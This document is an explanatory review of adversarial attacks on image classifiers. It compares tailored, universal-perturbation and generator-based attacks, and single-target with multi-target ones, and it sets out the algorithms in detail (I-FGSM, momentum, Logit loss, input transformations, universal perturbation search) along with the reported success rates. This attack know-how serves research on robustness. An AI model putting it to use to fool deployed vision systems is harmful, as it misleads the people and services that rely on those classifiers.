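# Instance-specific and instance-agnostic adversarial attacks, with one target class or many

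## What do the two distinctions mean?

An adversarial attack makes a small, deliberate change to an input so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. Most research on these attacks is about image classifiers, which take a picture and return a probability for each class on a fixed list. *Multi-attacks* (2023) traces the vulnerability to these attacks from the networks that Szegedy and colleagues studied in 2013 to large models such as CLIP, which matches pictures with text.

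Researchers classify these attacks in two ways. An instance-specific, or tailored, attack computes a new change for each picture. An instance-agnostic, or shared, attack learns once from many pictures and then applies what it learned to new ones without further search. The second distinction applies to attacks that steer the model towards a class the attacker chooses. A single-target attack can reach only one class, which is fixed during training. A multi-target attack takes the class as an input, so the attacker can name a different one each time.

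### Basic terms

Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a panda, and an attacker wants the label "dog" instead. Fang, Kong and colleagues use this pair as an example in *CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks*. The attacker adds a faint pattern, called the perturbation and written δ, to the photograph x. The altered photograph, x + δ, is an adversarial example if a person still sees a panda but the classifier gives a wrong label.

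A perturbation budget, written ε, keeps the pattern faint. Most experiments require ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖∞, the L-infinity norm, is the largest change to any single pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and the usual budget of 16/255 allows each to change by at most 16 steps, about 6% of the range. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than a hundred attacks, adopts this limit as common practice. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) allows 10 steps per value in some tests. *Once a MAN* (Han, Dong and colleagues, 2019) instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, which holds the root-mean-square change at 10 but lets a few pixels change much more. Success rates measured under different budgets are not directly comparable.

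In the white-box setting, the attacker holds the classifier's parameters and can calculate how each pixel affects the output. Wang and colleagues list three ways to proceed in the black-box setting, where the attacker lacks the parameters. The attacker can query the classifier and use its output scores, query it and use only the final label, or make no queries before the attack. In the third case, the attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate model, a different classifier that the attacker holds, and relies on the perturbation to work on the victim model too. An attack transfers if it is computed on one model and succeeds on another.

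An attack computed on one network often transfers only partially to others. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, a basic iterative attack computed on the network ResNet-50 caused ResNet-50 to misclassify 99.6% of images. Inception-v3, another convolutional network, misclassified 17.7% of the same images, and a vision transformer, which has a quite different architecture, misclassified 7.5%.

Those figures describe an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the victim outputs any label except the true one. A targeted attack on the panda succeeds only if the victim outputs the target class, "dog". The attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attack meets its goal, so the targeted and untargeted rates can be very different for the same set of images. In *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks*, Yang, Dong and colleagues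 (2021) trained an attack on the classifier VGG-16 to get any picture labelled "sea lion". They tested it on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, the standard collection with 1,000 classes. On VGG-16, the attack changed 95.3% of the labels, and 83.5% of the pictures were labelled "sea lion". On another classifier, ResNet-152, it changed 35.2% of the labels, but only 0.14% of the pictures, about 70, were labelled "sea lion".

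### Four objectives

A targeted attack minimises a loss, L(f(x + δ), c), where f is the surrogate, x is the image, δ is the perturbation and c is the target class. L decreases as f assigns c a higher probability, and is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of that probability. The attacks differ in what the attacker adjusts and in how many images and classes enter the loss. In every row of the table, the perturbation must stay within the budget ε.

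| Attack | What the attacker minimises | What the attacker adjusts | When the computing happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored | L(f(x + δ), c) for one image x | δ, for this image and class | After the image arrives, and again for every new image |
| Universal perturbation | Mean over images x of L(f(x + δ), c) | One δ for all images | Beforehand; a new image needs one addition |
| Single-target generator | Mean over images x of L(f(x + Gθ(x)), c), with c fixed | The weights θ of a network G | Beforehand; a new image needs one run of G |
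| Multi-target generator | Mean over images x and classes c of L(f(x + Gθ(x, c)), c) | The weights θ of a network G | Beforehand; a new image needs one run of G, for any class in the set |

In a tailored attack, the attacker looks for a single pattern the size of the picture. The attacker computes how the loss on this panda photograph responds to each pixel, changes the pixels slightly to lower the loss, and repeats. Three of the tailored attacks that Yang and colleagues compare run for 10, 20 and 300 rounds. The attacker has no particular reason to expect the resulting pattern to work on a photograph of a teapot, and starts over for that photograph.

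A universal perturbation is also a single pattern, but it has to lower the loss on average over a whole training set, so it isn't the best pattern for any one photograph. But Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that attacking a new photograph requires only adding the pattern to it, without computing a gradient.

With a generator, the attacker optimizes the weights of a network that takes an image and outputs a perturbation for it, rather than optimizing a pattern directly. The surrogate's weights stay fixed during training, and the attacker uses it only to score the generator's output. The attacker can discard the surrogate afterwards, as Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017) note in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*. In the single-target version, the target class "dog" is a constant in the loss, so the trained generator can't be switched to another target.

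Training the multi-target version involves drawing a random target class c for each image and giving it to the generator as a second input. Han and colleagues describe this as treating the target label as a discrete variable instead of a constant, and Yang and colleagues use nearly the same words. When using the trained generator, the attacker chooses c.

None of the four losses uses the image's true class, so an attacker aiming for a chosen class can train a universal perturbation or a generator on unlabelled photographs.

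Some of the objectives are also special cases of others. If a generator's output did not depend on the image, it would produce the same δ every time, which is a universal perturbation. Poursaeed and colleagues produce universal perturbations this way, by feeding the network one fixed random pattern in place of the photograph. A multi-target generator with a single class in its set is a single-target generator. For a given image and class, the tailored search ranges over every δ within the budget, including whatever a generator would have produced, so a complete search cannot end with a higher loss on the surrogate than a generator does. Real searches are incomplete, but the argument suggests that a shared attack could have an advantage mainly in time or on a victim that differs from the surrogate.

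A trained generator takes less time per image than a tailored attack. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, Yang and colleagues report about 15 milliseconds per image for a trained generator, about 130 for a 10-round tailored attack, and about 3,900 for a 300-round one. These times exclude the generator's training, so the generator saves time overall only when it is used on many images.

### Two things under the name "instance-agnostic"

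Yang and colleagues call an attack instance-agnostic if it learns a universal perturbation or a universal function (a generator) from the data distribution, "independent of specific instances". In *Dual-Flow*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) also include both kinds, writing that such attacks "learn perturbations based on data distributions rather than individual instances".

The name "instance-agnostic" fits a universal perturbation exactly, since the panda and the teapot receive the same pattern. It fits a generator less well, because a generator computes a separate pattern for each image. Chen and colleagues describe its output as "specific adversarial perturbations" for the sample it receives.

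Other authors draw the line elsewhere, so the same type of network is classified differently from paper to paper. Poursaeed and colleagues divide perturbations into universal and image-dependent, and they count a generator's output as image-dependent whenever the generator takes the image as input. *Multi-Task Adversarial Attack* (2020) lists generators under "per-instance" perturbations, together with the iterative methods that Yang and colleagues would call instance-specific.

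The disagreement is about terminology. Poursaeed and colleagues distinguish attacks by whether the pattern varies with the image. Yang and colleagues, and later Chen and colleagues, distinguish them by whether any learning remains once the image arrives. With a universal perturbation or a generator, all learning ends before the attacker sees the new image, and the attack uses no classifier after that.

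Chen and colleagues apply this test strictly. Several earlier attacks use diffusion models, a type of network behind many image generators, but also follow the attacked classifier's gradients while producing each adversarial example, so Chen and colleagues do not count them as instance-agnostic. Using a generative network does not by itself make an attack instance-agnostic.

The question about learning is more useful for estimating an attacker's effort, because the answer determines how much work each new image takes and whether that work requires a classifier. The question about the pattern probably matters more to a defender. A defender who has recovered a universal perturbation from one image knows exactly what to look for in the next, whereas one output of a generator gives only a hint of what the others look like.

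### Why the number of targets matters only for trained attacks

The two distinctions are not independent. To turn the panda into a viaduct instead of a dog, an instance-specific attacker changes only the target class c in the loss and runs the same program. Yang and colleagues note in passing that instance-specific attacks can specify any target during the optimisation. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether such an attack is single-target or multi-target. The attacker has to run the full optimisation for every image, whichever class is the target.

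When an attacker trains an attack beforehand, the training depends on the target class, so each additional class requires more training. A universal perturbation needs a separate pattern for each class, and a single-target generator needs a separate network, which must be trained and stored. Han and colleagues considered using a separate network for each class infeasible against real classification systems, which often have hundreds or thousands of categories. The need for separate models has also limited the comparisons researchers can make. When Yang and colleagues tested all 1,000 ImageNet classes, they left out the earlier shared attacks, which would each have required 1,000 trained models. They covered the classes with 20 multi-target generators of 50 classes each.

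The distinction between one target class and many doesn't apply to untargeted attacks, because the attacker doesn't choose a target class. The original universal perturbation of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues was untargeted, since it only had to change the label of most images.

The table below places a named method in each cell. MIM, an instance-specific attack that adds momentum to the iterative search, appears in both cells of its row. GAP, by Poursaeed and colleagues, can produce a universal perturbation for one chosen class. CD-AP is a single-target generator that Yang and colleagues use as a baseline. Han and colleagues present their network, MAN, as the first multi-target attack, and *Any Target Can be Offense* (2024) also describes it as the turning point from one target to many.

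| | One target class | Many target classes |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored | MIM | MIM, with a different c in each run |
| Shared, universal perturbation | GAP, in its universal mode | Multi-attack (borderline: for a given set of images) |
| Shared, generator | CD-AP | MAN |

Instance-agnostic attacks with many target classes are a borderline case, because a pattern that is identical for all images cannot change with the attacker's choice of class. *Multi-attacks* comes closest to an exception. It describes single perturbations that send many images to many different labels at once. The attacker computes such a perturbation for those particular images, though, so it is better understood as an instance-specific attack on a batch than as one to reuse on new images.

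### Other uses of "multi-target"

Even among papers on generators, "multi-target" has two senses. Han and colleagues use it for a single trained network that can produce adversarial examples for all the categories in a dataset. Yang and colleagues use it for the task of "crafting adversarial examples targeted at different classes". Only the first sense distinguishes one kind of method from another, because any targeted attack can attempt the task. The multi-target results of Yang and colleagues therefore include MIM and other tailored attacks, as well as CD-AP, for which they trained eight separate networks to cover eight classes.

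Similar terms also appear in work on different problems. In work on attacking several models at once, the targets are the models. For example, *Do Deep Minds Think Alike?* (2020) describes perturbations that fool one of two classifiers and leave the other unaffected. In robustness testing, the "MultiTargeted" attack of *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) aims at every class except the true one, but its purpose is untargeted because it is meant to find any error. *GAMA*, by Aich, Ta and colleagues, attacks "multi-object" scenes, such as a photograph of a sofa and a bottle, where "multi" refers to the objects in the picture and not to the classes an attacker can choose.

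## How is a perturbation made for one particular image?

Most tailored attacks search for a perturbation by following the gradient of the loss. For each pixel value in the photograph, the gradient shows whether a tiny increase would make the target class more or less likely on the surrogate, and at what rate.

### The iterative sign-gradient attack

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses up the whole budget in one step. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, replaced that step with many small ones, and researchers now call the result I-FGSM, with "I" for iterative. Kurakin and colleagues also gave it a targeted form, because an untargeted attack on ImageNet could succeed merely by turning one breed of sled dog into another. They aimed at the class that the network rated least likely for the clean image, but the formula works for any target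 class c:

δ₀ = 0

δᵢ₊₁ = Clip( δᵢ − α · sign(∇L(f(x + δᵢ), c)) )

Here α is the step size and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation. Each round has four steps:

1. The attacker adds the current perturbation to the panda photograph and runs the surrogate on the sum.
2. The attacker computes the gradient. A positive entry means that raising that pixel value would raise the loss and make "dog" less likely.
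3. The attacker keeps only the sign of each entry and moves the pixel value by α in the opposite direction.
4. The attacker clips the result, which means pulling back any value that has left the permitted range.

Clipping projects the perturbed image back into the budget. With a budget of 16, a pixel value of 100 can end between 84 and 116. If α is 2 and the gradient keeps its sign, the value reaches its limit after eight rounds and stays there. A value of 250 can rise only to 255, the maximum pixel value.

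Using the gradient's sign suits a budget that limits each pixel value separately. If the loss were linear in the pixels, the attacker would lower it most by moving every value to its limit, however small that value's gradient. The loss is actually curved, so the attacker takes small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Kurakin and colleagues used steps of size 1 and took 20 of them for a budget of 16. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) explains that PGD, a well-known variant, starts from a random perturbation instead of zero.

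### Momentum

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, changed the third step. Their attack, MI-FGSM, which many results tables list as MIM, takes the sign of a running total of gradients instead of the latest gradient:

gᵢ₊₁ = μ · gᵢ + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁

δᵢ₊₁ = Clip( δᵢ − α · sign(gᵢ₊₁) )

The decay factor μ sets how much of the old total is kept in each round, and setting μ = 0 reduces the method to I-FGSM. Dong and colleagues had noticed that gradients vary in size between rounds, so they divide each gradient by ‖∇L‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, to give every round equal weight. If the gradient at some pixel alternates between positive and negative, I-FGSM moves that pixel back and forth. In the running total, those alternating entries largely cancel, while entries that keep their sign build up.

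Dong and colleagues describe the problem they wanted to solve as a choice between underfitting and overfitting. In their untargeted tests with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, FGSM fooled the surrogate on 72.3% of images and Inception-v4 on 28.2%. I-FGSM fooled the surrogate on every image but Inception-v4 on only 22.8%. MI-FGSM also fooled the surrogate on every image, and it fooled Inception-v4 on 48.8%.

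Momentum helps much less when the attacker wants a particular class. In *On Success and Simplicity*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) found that adding momentum alone barely improved targeted transfer. They argue that momentum steadies the search direction but doesn't make it point more accurately toward the target class.

### Why success on the surrogate often fails to transfer

To succeed on the surrogate, the attacker only has to push the panda photograph across the surrogate's decision boundary (the surface in the space of images where the classifier's answer changes) into the region labelled "dog". The search exploits irregularities in that boundary near this photograph, and a separately trained victim has different ones.

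Dong and colleagues attribute transfer in general to networks learning similar boundaries around the same data point. That similarity helps a targeted attack less, because the attack must reach the region of one particular class out of the 999 wrong ones on ImageNet. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks*, say the main difficulty is that the gradient directions from an image towards a target class usually differ between networks.

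*Everywhere Attack* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) examined where in the picture the difference lies, using heat maps that mark the regions contributing most to a network's score for a class. In one example, the attack was computed on a surrogate, VGG-16, with the target "marmoset", and VGG-16's score came mainly from the lower part of a flower crown. For ResNet-50, the region that mattered for "marmoset" was at the lower right, where the attack had added nothing useful, and the attack failed. Over 200 images, the surrogate's region covered on average 38% of ResNet-50's region and 25% of Inception-v3's.

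Zhao and colleagues add a reason why targeted transfer takes more than crossing a decision boundary by chance. When they removed the limit on perturbation size, the patterns began to show recognisable features of the target class. They conclude that targeted transfer depends on features that many networks learn and that people also understand, whereas an untargeted attack can succeed with patterns that mean nothing to a person.

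### The fading gradient and the Logit attack

The usual loss, cross-entropy, makes it harder for the attacker to build up such features. A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit and written z, and then converts the logits to probabilities with the softmax function, p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ exp(z_j). The cross-entropy loss for target class c is therefore

L = −log p_c = −z_c + log Σ exp(z_j)

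and its derivative with respect to the target logit is −1 + p_c. When the surrogate gives "dog" a probability of 0.5, the derivative is −0.5. At 0.99 it is −0.01. Softmax probabilities approach one quickly, so after a modest number of rounds the loss hardly responds to further improvement, although the perturbation may still be far from convincing another network.

Zhao and colleagues drop the softmax and maximise the target logit directly, by minimising L = −z_c. The derivative of this loss with respect to the logit is −1 in every round, however confident the surrogate becomes. They also run the attack for 300 rounds, whereas earlier work on targeted transfer typically stopped at 20 or fewer. With ResNet-50 as surrogate and DenseNet-121 as victim, the extra rounds greatly increased the Logit attack's advantage over cross-entropy. The success rates were 29.3% for the Logit attack and 26.9%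 for cross-entropy after 20 rounds, and 72.5% and 42.6% after 300. Wang and colleagues use 300 rounds as the standard setting for targeted attacks and 10 for untargeted ones.

The usual account of the fading gradient is incomplete, because the sign function discards the gradient's size. *S4ST* (2024) gives the full cross-entropy gradient, in which every term shrinks as the surrogate becomes confident. If all the terms shrank in proportion, the signs, and so the steps, would stay the same. Size matters when the attacker adds gradients from different rounds without rescaling them, as Zeng and colleagues do. The large early gradients then outweigh the tiny later ones, and the search can hardly change direction. MI-FGSM rescales the gradients, so the more likely problem there is their direction. Cross-entropy pushes the image away from whichever other classes still have some probability on the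 surrogate, and these may not be the victim's closest alternatives.

Whether the Logit loss transfers better than cross-entropy depends on the target class. When Zhao and colleagues targeted the class ranked second for the clean image, cross-entropy did slightly better, with a success rate of 89.9% against 83.8% for the Logit loss. When they targeted the class ranked last of 1,000, the Logit loss succeeded on 52.8% and cross-entropy on 25.1%. Once the surrogate is confident, a perturbation probably needs little further improvement if the target class is nearby, but a lot if it is distant.

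A milder remedy keeps cross-entropy but slows its saturation. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) shows that under cross-entropy, the gap between the target logit and the highest other logit grows quickly and then levels off. According to Zeng and colleagues, the method divides the logits by a constant before the softmax, so that the target probability approaches one more slowly.

### Changing the image during the search

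Even with a better loss, the attacker still fits the perturbation to one surrogate model and one image. To reduce overfitting, several methods change the image slightly in each round, so a perturbation that works only for one exact arrangement of pixels no longer reliably lowers the loss.

*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) introduced DIM, or DI. In each round, with a set probability, the attacker resizes the altered picture at random and pads it before running the surrogate. TI, the translation-invariant method, aims for a perturbation that also works when the picture shifts by a few pixels. Computing a gradient for every shifted copy would be slow, so the attacker approximates the average of those gradients by blending each entry of a single gradient with its neighbours. Zhao and colleagues found that DI alone produced substantial targeted transfer,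 while TI alone changed little. They suggest this is because DI uses new random settings in every round, whereas TI's settings stay fixed. Combining DI, TI and momentum worked best. Wei and colleagues call this combination DTMI, and most of the later attacks build on it.

Researchers have since tried many other alterations. Guo, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation*, average the gradients from seven versions of the picture at different resolutions. L2T replaces the fixed choice with a learned search for the best transformation for each image. Liang, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, point out that such searches take much more computation and still depend on the list of transformations supplied to them. More flexible distortions can also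 be less effective. In their untargeted test, with perturbations made on ResNet-50 and tested on ConViT, momentum alone succeeded on 13.7% of images. Random changes of perspective raised this to 49.3%, but elastic warping, which is more flexible, reached only 23.0%.

Clean feature mixup (CFM) alters the features inside the surrogate. While optimising the perturbation for one image, the attacker mixes in features that the surrogate has computed from other, clean images in the same batch. Zeng and colleagues describe these as competitors, because the perturbation has to produce the target class despite evidence for something else. They note that CFM is not strictly a single-image method, since the search uses other images. It still produces a separate perturbation for each image.

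### Crops and blocks

Self-Universality (SU), the attack by Wei and colleagues, takes its variety from within the photograph. In each round the attacker cuts out a random crop covering a tenth of the picture, enlarges it to full size, and adds the same perturbation to the crop and to the whole photograph. The loss has three parts:

L(f(x + δ), c) + L(f(crop + δ), c) − λ · similarity

The first two push both pictures towards the target class. The third encourages the surrogate's intermediate features for the two pictures to be similar, as measured by the cosine of the angle between the feature vectors. In the panda example, the same δ must make the surrogate classify both the whole panda and an enlarged patch of fur or bamboo as a dog.

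Wei and colleagues tested the parts separately, using cross-entropy and averaging over four surrogates. The DTMI base had a targeted transfer rate of 9.8%. Adding the crops raised it to 10.9%, and adding the similarity term as well raised it to 15.6%. With only a few rounds, however, SU does worse than the base.

The Everywhere attack divides the perturbation as well as the picture. In each round, the attacker splits the altered image into a grid of 16 blocks and picks nine at random. For each chosen block, the attacker makes a frame that keeps the block in place and fills the rest with the dataset's average colour. The attacker then pushes all nine frames and the full picture towards the same target class. SU requires the complete pattern to work over different content, whereas Everywhere requires each part of the pattern to work almost alone. If the target class is "dog", the attacker is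 in effect placing many small dogs in the picture so that one falls where the victim's score for "dog" is most sensitive.

The heat maps partly support this explanation. With VGG-16 as the surrogate and cross-entropy as the loss, Everywhere raised the average coverage of ResNet-50's region from 38% to 65%. But average transfer from VGG-16 rose only from 0.2% to 10.2%, so mismatched regions can't be the only reason targeted attacks fail.

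### How a tailored perturbation comes to resemble a universal one

Both methods make a perturbation depend less on the image it was made for, and SU does so deliberately. Wei and colleagues reasoned that a universal perturbation aimed at one class works on many photographs because its features dominate the photographs' features. Networks trained on the same data learn similar features for that class, so a perturbation with dominant features should also work across networks.

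To check this, Wei and colleagues used DenseNet-121 to compute two perturbations for each photograph in their test set, one with I-FGSM and one with DTMI. They added each perturbation to all the other photographs and counted how many of them DenseNet-121 then assigned to the target class. For every source photograph, the DTMI perturbation succeeded on more of the others than the I-FGSM perturbation did. DTMI perturbations were already known to transfer better between networks, so Wei and colleagues inferred that more universal targeted perturbations also transfer better. They also found that adding one perturbation to different photographs made the network's features for them more alike, and that DTMI perturbations did so more than I-FGSM ones.

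The two attacks differ in three techniques at once, so comparing them can't establish that universality causes transfer. The gain from SU's similarity term is stronger evidence, because Wei and colleagues added that term specifically to make the perturbation's features dominate. It also made little difference whether they took the crops from the centre of the photograph, where the object usually is, or from the corners. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2024) extend the argument in *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* to simple transformations such as rescaling, which they say make a perturbation computed on a single image more universal.

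Zeng and colleagues also ran the attack on a plain grey image, which contains no object to exploit, and added the resulting pattern to 1,000 photographs. With cross-entropy on VGG-16, the pattern sent 19.2% of them to the target class, and adding Everywhere raised this to 61.5%. The Logit attack reached 64.9% without Everywhere and 70.5% with it. On Inception-v3, however, even the Logit attack with Everywhere reached only 5.0%, so how well a pattern made without a photograph works on real ones depends heavily on the network.

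## How can one fixed perturbation fool a model on most images?

A perturbation computed for one photograph sometimes works on others by accident. To build a universal perturbation, the attacker searches for one pattern δ, within the budget, that changes the classifier's output on as many photographs as possible.

### The original algorithm

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues build the pattern up one photograph at a time. The attacker starts with δ = 0 and a set of training photographs, and treats each photograph in turn:

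1. The attacker adds the current δ to the photograph and runs the classifier. If the label has already changed, the attacker moves on to the next photograph.
2. If the label has not changed, the attacker looks for the smallest extra change r that makes the classifier relabel x + δ + r. DeepFool, an earlier tailored attack, finds r approximately by treating the network as linear near the image.
3. The attacker adds r to δ.
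4. The attacker projects the sum back into the budget.

After each pass, the attacker measures the fooling rate, which is the share of photographs that the classifier labels differently once the perturbation is added. If the rate is still below a chosen threshold, the attacker starts another pass. Several passes may be necessary because a correction for one photograph ignores the others and can undo earlier progress. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) point out in *Universal Adversarial Training* that the passes are not guaranteed to converge.

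Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues obtained the rates below with an L-infinity budget of 10. They computed each perturbation from 10,000 ImageNet training photographs, about ten per class, and tested it on the 50,000 validation photographs.

| Network used to build the perturbation | Fooling rate on that network | Fooling rates on the other five |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1% to 71.8% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9% to 74.0% |
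| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5% to 50.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2% to 46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8% to 73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6% to 73.5% |

All six are convolutional networks from 2016 or earlier, so the rates are now mainly of historical interest, but they were surprising at the time. On CaffeNet, a universal perturbation with a Euclidean length of 2,000 fooled the network on about 85% of photographs, while a random pattern of the same length fooled it on only 10%.

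The attacker doesn't need many photographs. The algorithm used 500, one for every two classes, to produce a perturbation that fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation set. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) puts the number needed for a 50% fooling rate at around 2,000.

When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the training photographs, they got a different perturbation each time, and the cosine similarity between any two of the five they compared was at most 0.1. They also found that the perturbed photographs mostly received one of a few "dominant" labels, although the algorithm doesn't target any particular label.

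### Gradient descent on the average loss

The original algorithm is slow because DeepFool has to run separately for every photograph that still keeps its label. Shafahi and colleagues replaced it with gradient steps on the average loss. Their method with sign steps is close to I-FGSM, except that in each round the attacker draws a batch of photographs, adds the same δ to all of them, and averages the gradients before taking the sign. For a target class c, the update is

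δ ← Clip( δ − α · sign( mean over the batch of ∇L(f(x + δ), c) ) )

In an untargeted attack, the attacker raises the loss for each photograph's own label instead, so the minus becomes a plus. Because cross-entropy has no upper limit, the attacker could drive up the average by making the classifier extremely wrong about a few photographs and leaving the rest alone. Shafahi and colleagues therefore cap each photograph's loss at a constant, so that a photograph already well past the boundary adds nothing more. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018) also caps the loss, at −log 0.2, so the attacker gains nothing by pushing the correct class's probability below 0.2.

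Shafahi and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a perturbation budget of 8. Their classifier was 95.2% accurate on clean images. Plain gradient steps reduced its accuracy to 42.6%, and versions that used momentum, gradient signs or the Adam optimiser reduced it to between 13% and 14%. They report that the method learns a universal perturbation 13 times faster than the original algorithm.

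Optimizing with batch gradients also finds stronger perturbations. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, used this approach with Adam and the same budget of 10 as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. Their untargeted fooling rates were 94.3% on VGG-16 and 88.9% on GoogLeNet, compared with 78.3% and 78.9% for the original algorithm. The early figures therefore understated how vulnerable these networks were.

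Researchers have since applied the approach outside image classification. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026) uses gradient ascent on the average loss to attack neural networks that decode messages sent over a noisy channel. Other researchers still look for alternatives to gradients, such as the evolutionary search in *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026).

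### The price of sharing

A universal perturbation has to serve every photograph at once, and on a model the attacker knows fully, this can only hurt. For a surrogate f, a target class c and a fixed budget, the lowest losses that the attacker can reach are in this order:

mean over x of [ min over δ of L(f(x + δ), c) ]
≤ min over θ of [ mean over x of L(f(x + Gθ(x)), c) ]
≤ min over δ of [ mean over x of L(f(x + δ), c) ]

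The top line is the best tailored attack, the middle line the best generator, and the bottom line the best universal perturbation. The first inequality holds because the tailored search covers everything a generator could output. The second requires that some setting of the weights θ makes the generator output the best universal perturbation for every image. The argument also holds when the loss is 0 for a success and 1 for a failure, so it applies to success rates too.

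Mummadi and colleagues prove the untargeted version for tailored and universal perturbations, and for the cases in between, where groups of images share a perturbation. Suppose the groups merge so that images share a perturbation in pairs, then in fours, then in eights. Doubling the group size never helps the attacker, because each of the two merged groups could already have used the perturbation they now share.

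A small example shows where the loss comes from. Suppose that a classifier is linear in four pixels, and that the attacker has to raise the score for "dog", relative to its closest rival, by 5.8 on both the panda and the teapot. The gradients of that score are

panda: (3, 1, −1, 2)
teapot: (2, −1, −2, 1)

A tailored attack moves each pixel by ε in the direction of that pixel's gradient, so the gain is ε times the sum of the gradients' absolute values. The gain is 7ε for the panda and 6ε for the teapot. At ε = 1, both gains exceed 5.8, so both attacks succeed.

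Now the attacker has to use the same perturbation for both images. The gradients agree in sign on the first, third and fourth pixels, and moving those pixels to their limits gives the panda 6ε and the teapot 5ε. The gradients disagree on the second pixel, where raising the value helps the panda and hurts the teapot by the same amount. The best compromise is to lower it by ε/2, which gives each image a gain of 5.5ε. The attacker cannot do better on both images, because the two gains never add up to more than 11ε.

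At ε = 1, the shared perturbation fails to fool the model on either image. The attacker could change the second pixel to favour one image, but the attack would then succeed only on that image, for a success rate of 50% instead of the 100% that tailored attacks achieve. To fool the model on both images, the shared perturbation needs an ε of at least 5.8 / 5.5, or about 1.055, while the tailored attacks need only 0.967. A generator that distinguishes the panda from the teapot could output the two tailored perturbations, so it would also need only 0.967.

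The example also shows why it helps to cap each image's loss. The average gain is 5.5ε whatever value the attacker gives the second pixel, so the plain average doesn't favor the compromise. If each image's gain is capped at 5.8 and ε is slightly above 1.055, the compromise gives the highest average.

On real networks, universal perturbations need far more extra budget than the 9% in this example. According to Shafahi and colleagues, universal attacks on ImageNet had used a budget of 10, whereas untargeted tailored attacks often do considerable damage with a budget of 2. Mummadi and colleagues tried to make an undefended network that labels every pixel of a street scene output the labels of one particular other scene. A universal perturbation needed a budget of about 20, and a tailored one roughly 3.

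Mummadi and colleagues compared the two kinds of perturbation on one street scene, using a network they had trained to resist universal perturbations. The image-specific perturbation added patterns from the target scene and weakened existing details, such as the edges of windowsills. They suggest that a universal perturbation can only add patterns, because the attacker doesn't know where such details will be in the next image. The universal perturbation they tested added stronger patterns than the image-specific one did.

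### Why universal perturbations exist

Given this price, it needs explaining that a single pattern with a budget of 10 works on most photographs at all.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues try to explain universal perturbations by the shape of the decision boundary. If the boundary near each photograph faced in an unrelated direction, the best universal perturbation would have to be about as long as a random perturbation that fools the classifier. On ImageNet, a random perturbation needs a Euclidean length of about 20,000 to fool the classifier on a typical photograph, ten times the length of their universal perturbation. They therefore suspect that the boundaries near different photographs are related.

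To test this, they computed the smallest tailored perturbation for each of many photographs. Each is perpendicular to the nearest part of the boundary, so its direction shows which way the boundary faces there. They made these directions the columns of a matrix and computed its singular values, which measure how much of the collection lies along each of a set of perpendicular axes. The values fell much faster than for random directions, so most of the boundary directions lie in a subspace with few dimensions. They then drew a random pattern of length 2,000 from the subspace spanned by the first 100 axes and added it to new photographs. It fooled CaffeNet on nearly 38% of them, compared with 10% for a pattern drawn from the whole space.

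This is good evidence that the subspace matters, but it accounts for less than half of the 85% that the algorithm achieves. A shared axis is also not enough. With a linear classifier and two classes, every boundary direction lies on one line, but a perturbation that pushes one class across the boundary pushes the other further from it. A universal perturbation probably also needs a push in the same direction to fool many photographs, and the dominant labels suggest that it does. With 1,000 classes, a pattern that pushes photographs towards one class can cause errors on photographs from the other 999.

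Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, start from the layers inside the network. A layer's Jacobian, J(x), is the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to the pixel values. When δ is small, adding it changes the layer's output by about J(x)δ. The attacker therefore looks for the pattern that these matrices stretch most, over a whole batch of photographs:

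maximise the sum over x of ‖J(x)δ‖, raised to the power q, with ‖δ‖∞ = 10

Here ‖·‖ is the q-norm, and Khrulkov and Oseledets used q = 10 in most of their tests. The solution is a generalised leading singular vector of the stacked Jacobians. The attacker finds it by repeatedly multiplying a pattern by the stacked matrix and then by its transpose, with adjustments for the chosen norms. For 64 photographs and one layer of VGG-19, storing the matrix would take about 30 terabytes, so they compute the products without forming it.

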